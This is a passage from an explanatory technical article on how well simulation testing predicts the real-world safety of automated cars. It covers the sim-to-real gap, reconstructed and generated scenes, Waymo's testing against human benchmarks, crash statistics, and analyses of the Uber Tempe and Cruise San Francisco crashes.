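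To measure errors in the vehicle's motion, the team recorded steering and throttle commands from the real car and replayed them in the simulator. The simulated car's turning circle was 45% smaller than the real car's on left turns and 14% smaller on right turns. The team suspects that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns only. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests removed nearly all of this error, as expected, because the same physical car was responding to the same commands.

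Although 45% is a large error, it seems to have had little effect on whether the modular system passed. The system's controller constantly compares the car's position with the planned path, so it can correct a turn that is too tight. A full-size car about to hit a pedestrian may not have time to correct its path.

| Source of the gap | How an experiment isolated it |
|---|---|
| Images and other sensor data | The Munich team supplied true obstacle positions, and compared simulated with mixed-reality sensor data while the real car moved |
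| Vehicle dynamics | The Munich team replayed the same commands in the simulated and the real car |
| Timing and delay | None did. The Munich team deliberately kept delays similar by running the driving software on one workstation in every kind of test |
| Other road users | None did. The dummy followed a programmed movement, the Munich obstacles stood still, and the track in *Mind the Gap!* was empty |

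Fremont and colleagues list the different computers in the simulator and the car as a possible cause of the mismatches they found, but they did not test this separately. The lack of evidence on other road users matters for the simulated merges described earlier, since Apollo passed some of them only because the other vehicle stopped. Repeating such a merge with a dummy vehicle programmed to stop would confirm the pass, but it would not show whether human drivers would stop.

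### Simulators built from recorded drives

If simulated images cause many of the wrong results, developers can try to build the simulator from real ones. They start with camera images from a recorded drive, along with the position of the camera for each image and often lidar data. From these, a program builds a three-dimensional model of the street. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as millions of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To calculate the colour C of a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the blobs along it:

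C = c_1·α_1 + c_2·α_2·(1 − α_1) + c_3·α_3·(1 − α_1)·(1 − α_2) + ...

Here c_i is the colour of the i-th blob and α_i its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The factors in brackets account for the light that nearer blobs block. If a red blob with an opacity of 0.8 stands in front of a solid grey wall, the pixel is 80% red and 20% grey.

At first the blobs produce a poor picture. The program compares it with the recorded image, adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference and repeats this for the whole drive. Once the pictures match, the program can move the virtual camera half a metre to the left and calculate an image nobody recorded. Developers usually model other vehicles separately so they can move or remove them.

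This turns a recorded drive into a closed-loop test, because the tested car can leave the recorded path and still receive new images. The images also contain the worn lane markings, reflections and clutter of a particular street, which would take an artist a long time to model. The three simulators in the junction tests described earlier use such reconstructed scenes.

The model is less reliable where the camera recorded little. If a parked van hid a driveway throughout the drive, the program has no information about the driveway, but a simulated car that swerves around the van will need an image of it. Shadows are also difficult, because the modeled surfaces of a street recorded at noon include the noon shadows.

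Distances can be wrong without any visible error in the original images. Suppose the camera saw a pole from only a narrow range of directions, and the program places it 20 metres away when it is 22. The pole may look right from the recorded path. But if the tested car is two metres to one side of that path, the pole appears about half a degree from its correct direction, or 17 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees.

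The images therefore tend to become less reliable as the tested car moves away from the recorded path, which it also does when the driving network starts to fail. If the car then leaves the road, the network may have made a mistake it would also make in reality, or it may have reacted to a badly drawn kerb. Lambertenghi and colleagues count such images as synthetic even when a program has learned their appearance from real data, so a test that uses them is still a simulation, however closely they resemble photographs.

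### Generated images

Generative models can produce images of conditions that nobody recorded. One type, CycleGAN, translates simulated images into realistic ones. One network learns the translation and another learns to reverse it. They are trained so that a third network classifies the translated images as real and the images translated back match the originals. Developers therefore don't need matching pairs of simulated and real images.

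The *Mind the Gap!* experiment used this method to measure the physical car's position in its lane. The team translated simulated images for which they knew the car's exact position, then trained a network on them to estimate the physical car's position from its camera images. The network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the width of the road. The translation evidently preserved the position of the road well enough for this purpose, but the translation model had thousands of images of one short track to learn from.

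Stocco describes a simulator that uses a diffusion model to edit each camera image before the driving network receives it. The model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the camera image and a written instruction such as "change season to autumn". Another program checks that the road and the objects on it have stayed the same. According to Stocco, such tests exposed failures in places where ordinary simulation had suggested there were none. Other generative simulators, such as Waymo's World Model, create whole scenes.

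A generative model fills gaps in its data with whatever its training makes likely. If it has seen thousands of upright lorries and hardly any overturned ones, it may draw an overturned lorry with wheels in the wrong place or leave it out. Image translation can also blend objects together or make their colours spread. In closed loop, the images must also be consistent with each other, because a pedestrian whose coat changes colour from one image to the next could confuse a tracker in a way that a real pedestrian would not.

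The usual image-quality scores are a poor check on generated images. Stocco compared many of them with the behaviour of two networks, one that detects vehicles and one that keeps a car in its lane. Scores for single images correlated at most weakly with the networks' errors, and for some of the data several correlated in the wrong direction. Scores that compare whole sets of images sometimes did much better, but two of the three were inconsistent between the tasks. An image can look good to a person and still lack detail that a network relies on, so testers should also compare what the network does with the generated image and with the real one.

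### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The Munich experiment from 2025 measured agreement between simulation and real driving directly, as did *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real* (Buitenweg, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Buitenweg trained driving networks in CARLA, then tested them in a much simpler simulator, Gym-Duckietown, and on a small robot car. Performance in Gym-Duckietown correlated strongly with performance on the physical track. Gym-Duckietown has plain graphics, but it models the kind of track the robot drove on, so a close match to the test site may be more useful than detailed scenery.

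As with the NAVSIM scores, a strong correlation doesn't show that the best-ranked network is safe. If three networks complete 90%, 80% and 70% of their simulated runs but only 50%, 40% and 30% of their real ones, the correlation is perfect even though the simulator overestimates each by 40 percentage points.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street with parked cars and a 30 km/h limit. They applied 72 disturbances, such as rain, snow and sensor noise, to camera and lidar data, first in recordings and then while the car was driving. Some camera disturbances that had little effect on the network's output in the recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others changed the output considerably but hardly affected the driving. Lidar disturbances affected object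 detection more consistently, but this effect only weakly predicted which of them would cause a failure.

This study compares recordings, rather than a simulator, with real driving. It confirms on a full-size car what the earlier simulations had shown about open-loop tests. The most detailed models of snow and fog were too slow to run in the moving car, which illustrates the problem of delay, so the team used simpler ones. However, training the camera network on disturbed images also improved its driving in real rain and glare, which is some evidence that the artificial disturbances resemble real ones in ways that affect a network.

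Testers can also compare two simulators. Stocco reports that failures on which several simulators agree are more often valid. The comparison mainly helps remove false alarms. If testers keep only the failures that occur in both simulators, they discard any real failure that only one of them can reproduce. Both simulators may also lack the condition that would make the real car fail.

### From a model car to a full-size one

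A car one sixteenth of full size has real sensors and motors, but its motion does not scale up neatly. Take a bend with a radius of one metre. At 1.4 metres per second, the top speed in *Mind the Gap!*, the sideways acceleration is

v² / r = 1.4² / 1 ≈ 2 m/s².

If every length is 16 times larger and the timing stays the same, the car takes a 16-metre bend at 22 metres per second. Its sideways acceleration is then 31 metres per second squared, about three times what ordinary tyres can provide. To keep the acceleration at 2 metres per second squared, the large car can drive at only 5.6 metres per second. It then takes four times as long as the model to get round the bend, so a 50-millisecond delay on the model corresponds to 200 milliseconds on the large car. A model with the same electronics as the large car therefore cannot have both realistic tyre forces and realistic delays.

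Speed also affects sensing. At 1.4 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops within 16 centimetres. At 50 km/h, it needs 16 metres, so it has to detect a pedestrian from much farther away, where she takes up far fewer pixels. The depth sensor on the Munich car had a range of five metres. The researchers also didn't reproduce the suspension and weight of a real car, and they ran the driving software on a workstation instead of a computer in the vehicle.

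The 29% false-pass rate from *Mind the Gap!* therefore can't be applied to a production car. A full-size car with better sensors and a carefully measured simulator could have a lower rate, but faster traffic and less time to correct mistakes could raise it. The Munich team expects similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but of a different magnitude. The Lincoln's near miss shows that false passes occur at full size, but 15 runs at one junction are not enough to estimate how often.

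## Waymo: simulation results beside the road record

Waymo has a large fleet of full-size cars, so it can compare its simulations with what happens on the road. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it has described several of its simulation methods in detail. Waymo staff wrote or co-wrote nearly everything available on the simulations, but outsiders have examined part of the road record.

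### How simulation enters a release decision

Waymo uses several kinds of test. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes scenario tests that range from basic driving skills to emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) adds that the company runs "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large volumes of recorded driving. These runs can expose situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

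Another method is to simulate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* and published the predicted contacts along with the real ones. This is more informative than counting takeovers, since many takeovers are probably unnecessary. But the predictions depend on what other road users would have done next, which nobody can check because the takeover changed what happened.

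### Collision-avoidance tests against an attentive human

Waymo's most fully documented method covers emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Before the company started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran the release candidate through more than 13,000 such scenarios in software-in-the-loop simulation. About half involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest another vehicle.

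Most scenarios began on a test track, where staff acted out a conflict at a safe distance while a car's sensors recorded it. Engineers then edited the recording to move the other road users closer or make them faster, so that the simulated car would have to brake or swerve hard. When a scenario was too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one with trams, they built it entirely by computer.

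To pass, the car had to do at least as well as a simulated human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its response time follows a straight line fitted to records of real drivers:

response time = a + b · (ramp-up time)

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. People respond sooner to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that drifts slowly. Waymo makes the benchmark stricter by lowering a, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. NIEON also has an advantage over any real driver, because the program tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the one with the best outcome.

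Kusano and colleagues compared the car with NIEON on the number of collisions and serious-injury events. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The car met the requirement to match or beat NIEON on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, as well as for all vehicles together and for all pedestrians and cyclists together.

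The groups keep good results with cyclists from hiding bad ones at red lights, but many good and bad results can still cancel out within a group. A group contains about 370 scenarios on average. If the car and NIEON each collide in 20 of them, the car passes, even if they collide in different scenarios and an attentive person would have avoided all of the car's collisions. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the car to do better than NIEON in every scenario.

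The result is also not a crash rate, and Waymo says it did not intend to estimate one this way. The company deliberately avoided filling the set with scenarios in which NIEON always crashes or never does, and it did not weight scenarios by how often they occur in traffic.

### Checking the simulator and the list of scenarios

Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. To pass the check, the simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at any given moment, which usually means that it braked no earlier.

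Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator is conservative by both criteria. But the criteria concern totals, so they can miss false passes, where a scenario is collision-free in simulation but ends in a collision on the track. For example, if eight of the 70 scenarios end in a collision in simulation and six do on the track, the simulator meets the first criterion even if all six were collision-free in simulation. Without a scenario-by-scenario comparison like the one Fremont and colleagues published for their Lincoln, readers can't work out a false-pass rate. Even a perfect match in 70 independent runs would allow a rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. The track runs also use only soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so the 52% of scenarios with another vehicle have no equivalent check.

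Waymo takes some care with two problems from earlier sections, timing and variation between runs. The simulator delays each program's output by the 95th percentile of that program's delay in a real car, so the simulated car doesn't react unrealistically fast. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times, the number of collisions in a group of scenarios usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group.

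Kusano and colleagues also tested whether the list of scenarios was complete. They took 419 simulated collisions based on road-testing events in which a safety driver had taken over and another road user had caused the conflict. The existing list did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Almost half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. The list did already cover most of the conflicts, as the company points out, but 25% is a large share to find missing after more than ten years of road testing. This is the most useful number in the paper because a pass rate on the existing list cannot measure how much the list leaves out.

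### Fatal crashes with the driver replaced

The tests above use invented or altered conflicts, whereas *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) uses real fatal crashes. The researchers collected the fatal crashes of 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's service already operated, and reconstructed the vehicles' movements for 72 of them. They then replaced one human driver at a time with the simulated Waymo car. It replaced the driver who had started the conflict in 52 simulations and the one who had to respond in 39.

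| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 100% | – | – |
| Had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car from behind.

The 100% result is not very surprising, because people start fatal crashes by speeding, driving drunk or ignoring a red light, and a program that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will not do those things. The simulation mostly confirms that the software follows its rules in these 52 cases. It could not reveal a mistake that only an automated car makes, because every crash in the collection came from human driving.

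The 82% has a different weakness. The human drivers used for comparison had all failed to avoid these crashes, so almost any other driver would do better on average. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by giving NIEON the same task. In 16 reconstructed conflicts, the Waymo car prevented 12 collisions and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%.

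Any sober, attentive driver would therefore provide most of the benefit in these conflicts. The benefit is still real, because a robotaxi is always sober and human drivers sometimes aren't. But the evidence that the car responds better than an attentive person is only two crashes out of 16, which could easily be chance. Kusano and colleagues cited a version of the 2026 publication with the same title and the same 84% in 2022, so the results probably describe software from that year or earlier.

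Each reconstruction ran only once, although police reports leave some doubt about speeds and positions. A car that avoids a collision by half a metre in one run might not avoid it if the other vehicle were slightly faster. The 2021 paper excludes this kind of variation from its scope and cautions against treating the results as a full estimate of the safety benefit.

### The Reference Driver

Someone has to decide when the surprising event begins for NIEON, and the model has only a few evasive manoeuvres. In June 2026 *Nature Communications* published a more general model by researchers from Delft University of Technology and Waymo. Waymo (2026) calls this model the Reference Driver, or ReD, and says it uses it to assess its cars. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

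1. The modelled driver estimates the distance and speed of another vehicle from how large it appears and how fast it grows. Slow growth goes unnoticed.
2. It predicts many possible paths for that vehicle and favours those that obey traffic rules, until the vehicle clearly breaks one.
3. It checks how badly its current plan fits these predictions and adds up the misfit, called surprise, over time.
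4. When the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a new plan. Otherwise it continues with the old one.

The third and fourth steps produce the response time. In simplified form,

E_t = E_(t−1) + λ · s_t,

where s_t is the surprise at step t and λ determines how quickly it builds up. The driver makes a new plan once E_t reaches 1. In one simulated run, the vehicle ahead began to brake and the modelled driver took 0.6 seconds to notice. Surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving the foot to the brake took 0.2, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

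Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, one where the vehicle ahead brakes and one where an oncoming vehicle crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested the model, without further adjustment, on a third situation, where a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's typical response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of volunteers in a Canadian driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about human responses, since it could not have been tuned to those volunteers.

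A realistic model of human drivers also reproduces their failures. When an oncoming vehicle headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, ReD crashed in 82% of runs, and most human volunteers crashed too. If Waymo required its car only to match ReD in this scenario, a car that crashed in 82% of runs would pass. When the researchers let ReD consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52% of runs. The pass mark therefore depends on how many plans the tester lets ReD consider, and a regulator might reasonably want a reference driver that plans faster than the average volunteer.

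The published tests cover only conflicts between two vehicles. Schumann and colleagues say that the model still needs additional ways to perceive movement across the driver's view, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and better ways to reason about several road users hidden behind obstacles. The model also assumes that other road users don't react to the driver. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test these limits. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025), a study by university researchers, examined similar benchmarks in United Nations rules, but not Waymo's model.

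### A child in Santa Monica

Waymo publicly cited a human reference model after one of its driverless cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car during the morning drop-off and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

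If that is right, the car made the accident much less dangerous, because an impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. The model was presumably NIEON, since *Nature Communications* did not accept the ReD paper until May.

A short calculation shows how much the claim depends on the response time. Suppose both drivers start at 17 miles per hour (7.60 metres per second) and brake at 8 metres per second squared. Before the impact, the Waymo car brakes over

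(7.60² − 2.68²) / 16 ≈ 3.2 metres,

and the modelled human over

(7.60² − 6.26²) / 16 ≈ 1.2 metres.

The modelled human driver therefore starts braking two metres later, or about 0.26 seconds at that speed, and this delay accounts for the whole difference between 6 and 14 miles per hour. If the modelled driver first saw the child that much earlier, the difference would disappear, and if that much later, the delay would double. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying NIEON to some scenarios requires expert judgement.

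Waymo's announcement gave the speeds but not the child's path, when the child came into view or the response time, so an outsider could not use it to repeat the calculation. Peer reviewers assessed the model but did not check this use of it. Some features of NIEON, such as its choice of the best manoeuvre and its quicker responses to pedestrians, would make the comparison stricter for Waymo's car.

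The starting speed matters even more. The 2026 reconstruction study distinguishes avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun from staying out of the conflict, and NIEON covers only the first. NIEON seems to start from the situation that the car has created. Kusano and colleagues mention a software version that braked earlier for pedestrians, and this also changed when NIEON began its evasive manoeuvres.

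A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared, on seeing a school, other children and double-parked cars. At 12 miles per hour, a driver with the same response time and braking as the modelled human would cover less distance before braking and then need only 1.8 metres to stop. For any response time over 0.3 seconds, the car would stop before reaching the child. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had been cautious enough given the school and the children nearby, and a figure that assumes a starting speed of 17 miles per hour does not show whether it was. Waymo says that ReD can model such early caution, but the three published situations all begin with another vehicle's mistake.

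### Elephants and school buses

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can produce scenes its cars have never encountered (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program trained on a huge collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. Waymo's version produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can steer the simulated car along a new route, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or ask in words for a different time of day or weather. The examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

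The World Model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo says the model's output stays realistic even when the simulated car goes so far from the original route that a reconstruction of the recorded drive would break down. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. There is therefore no public measure of how often a pass in a generated scene is false.

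One of Waymo's recalls came after its cars drove past stopped school buses, an ordinary situation on the road. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus had been partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible to the car from there. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year.

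Waymo's collision-avoidance tests could hardly have caught this fault, even with a school bus in the scenario, because they count collisions and serious injuries in conflicts that someone else starts. A car that drives past a stopped bus creates the danger itself, and it may not hit anyone. A test for this fault would have to require the car to stay stopped until the bus's lights go off. Waymo also tests ordinary driving skills, but it isn't clear whether those tests lacked the right situations, such as a bus seen from a driveway, or whether the simulated car passed the tests and the real one behaved differently. The first problem would call for more scenarios and the second for a better simulator.

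In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 17 November. The Austin district reported further violations after that date, so this first repair had not fully worked. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry.

Engineers would test such a repair by replaying the recorded violations with the new software, but passing all 19 would be weak evidence that it works in other encounters. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and even that may not be enough for a large fleet. If the fleet's cars meet 200 stopped buses on a school day, a 1% failure rate means two illegal passes that day.

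### What the crash figures show

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) compares crashes involving Waymo cars with those of people driving in the same areas over the same period, regardless of fault. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

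| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | over 220 million, to March 2026 | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| All police-reportable crashes | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer | – |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed | 82% fewer | – |
| Single-vehicle crashes | – | 85% fewer |

The two figures for injuries agree closely, though they cover different periods and use different methods. The IIHS researchers had to sort the crashes to make the comparison fair, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Of 736 public-road crashes involving automated cars from several companies, the researchers judged that only 22% would normally have been reported to the police. In 64 of those, the automated car was a Waymo without a driver.

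Sixty-four crashes are enough for a fairly precise estimate. If the crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly, the 95% interval for the 68% reduction runs from about 59% to 75%. The interval doesn't include any error in judging which crashes were reportable. Results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

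The 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on far fewer events. If human drivers would have had 50 such crashes over the same distance, a 94% reduction would leave three, which is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere between 82% and 99%. Deaths are too rare to compare. Even over the more than 270 million miles Waymo has since reached, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents at the national rate used earlier.

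IIHS analyzed the data independently, but the crash reports came from the companies and Waymo supplied its mileage voluntarily. Other operators publish no such mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that driverless cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale and that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

These figures make it hard to argue that Waymo's simulations let through a car that crashes as often as human drivers do. They are much weaker evidence that the simulations are accurate. Each version of the software also went through track tests, hardware tests and supervised driving, and Waymo opened its service a small area at a time. Any of these could explain the low crash rate, even if the collision-avoidance tests contributed nothing.

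The road record could directly confirm a simulation only if the simulation had produced a numerical prediction. The collision-avoidance tests produced none, because their scenarios were not weighted. The reconstructed crashes come closer, since the simulated car never started a conflict in 52 attempts. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes on the road than human drivers, which is consistent with that result. But the reduction was not complete, and most of those crashes were probably minor, so the road record supports the simulation only loosely.

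A crash rate also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash. The illegal passes in Austin don't count toward it unless a car hits someone, and a robotaxi that delays a fire crew by stopping in front of their engine doesn't count either. Waymo could therefore have a very low crash rate even if its tests for both kinds of failure had gaps.

Waymo could make its simulations easier to judge by publishing, before each release, how many collisions, hard-braking events and traffic violations it expects per million miles, and later publishing the actual numbers. Hard-braking events and violations are common enough to expose a wrong prediction within months.

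## Two crashes that testing did not prevent: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Investigators have published detailed timelines of two crashes in which an automated car hit a pedestrian. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Unlike a fleet's crash rate, these timelines largely show which part of the driving system went wrong, and they allow an informed guess at which tests would have exposed the faults beforehand.

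### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognized

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) documents the first crash. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour on a dry, lit road. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

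| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along that lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
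| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time and the software tracked her until the crash, but it mispredicted her path because of two design rules. First, whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Second, it based the new prediction on the new classification, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle would normally follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. She had been walking across the road for several seconds, but after each change the software predicted her path as if it had just detected her.

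Classifying her correctly would have helped only somewhat, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might want to cross. It could predict a crossing only from her measured speed, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared each second, which was not enough to avoid the collision. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to prevent hard braking for false alarms. After that second, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

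The one-second wait looks like the worst of these decisions, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. If braking builds up at a constant rate j, the car's speed after t seconds has fallen by

Δv = j · t² / 2.

The car was about 22 metres away when the wait began. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour with j = 5, and to about 23 with j = 20, the limit Uber adopted after the crash. Both estimates ignore brake delays and the woman's own movement. The wrong predictions mattered more, because 2.5 seconds before impact the car was about 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's original limits.

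The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reason to doubt this safeguard, since it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules through video checks in less than a year. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

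### San Francisco: a second collision and a dangerous manoeuvre

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate its crash. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's report together with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and did not review the company's safety processes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both reports and read them more critically.

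The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side at a green light. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
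| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
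| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her. Within a second of that first collision, it was losing track of her. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it could not reliably identify it.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that command was needed. The conclusion is more convincing for human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

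The car then misidentified where it had been hit, which was worse than reacting late. To locate the impact, its collision program combined the detected impact with the latest tracking data. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front bumper that the lidar sensors used for this purpose could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The program therefore classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car.

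The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. Because it mistook this collision for a side impact, it instead directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane to get it out of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so it started to move. Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even with the impact location wrong.

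A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### What tests of the parts could have shown

The investigators found no broken sensor or computer in either car. Most of the faults therefore fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

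Uber's software would probably have done well on a test that counted detections, because in Tempe it detected the woman early and kept tracking her. A test on consecutive sensor recordings could have exposed the changing classifications if the recordings included people pushing bicycles. Engineers could also have exposed the fault within minutes by giving the prediction program a steadily moving object, changing the object's classification every half second and looking at the predicted path. But the program would have passed a test that only checked it against its specification, because it was designed to discard an object's history when the classification changed.

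Cruise needed a component test that combined an impact signal with lidar data from a person lying against the bumper, then checked whether the program located the impact at the front. A dummy on a test track could have supplied those data. An ordinary pedestrian-detection test would not have been enough. Another component test, comparing the map with the street, could have found the mislabelled lane edge.

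Component tests could therefore have found most of these faults separately, at least in hindsight, but they would have been less useful for showing how serious the faults were. For example, misidentifying which side of the car was hit can look like a minor error if the test doesn't include the driving decision that depends on it.

### What the simulator would have needed

Suppose Uber's closed-loop tests had included a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road. If the simulator had supplied a perfect list of objects, with her position and the label "pedestrian" at every step, the software could have predicted her path from her speed. The simulated car might well have braked in time, giving a false pass. To reproduce the crash, the simulator would have needed sensor data realistic enough to confuse the classification, or a program that deliberately changed her label. The rest of the scenario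 is simple, with one pedestrian crossing a straight, dry road at a steady speed.

In a simulation without the operator, the car would have hit the pedestrian, but testers could have counted that run as acceptable by assuming that an operator would intervene. A fair test of the car and operator together would have included an operator who looks away for five seconds and hears an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

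The San Francisco crash would have been much harder to reproduce:

- The simulated traffic would have had to include drivers who hit pedestrians, unlike the standard drivers in SUMO.
- The pedestrian would have had to be carried by one vehicle, fall in front of another and lie partly outside the view of its lidar. A simulator that moves pedestrians around as upright figures cannot produce the misleading view of a raised leg.
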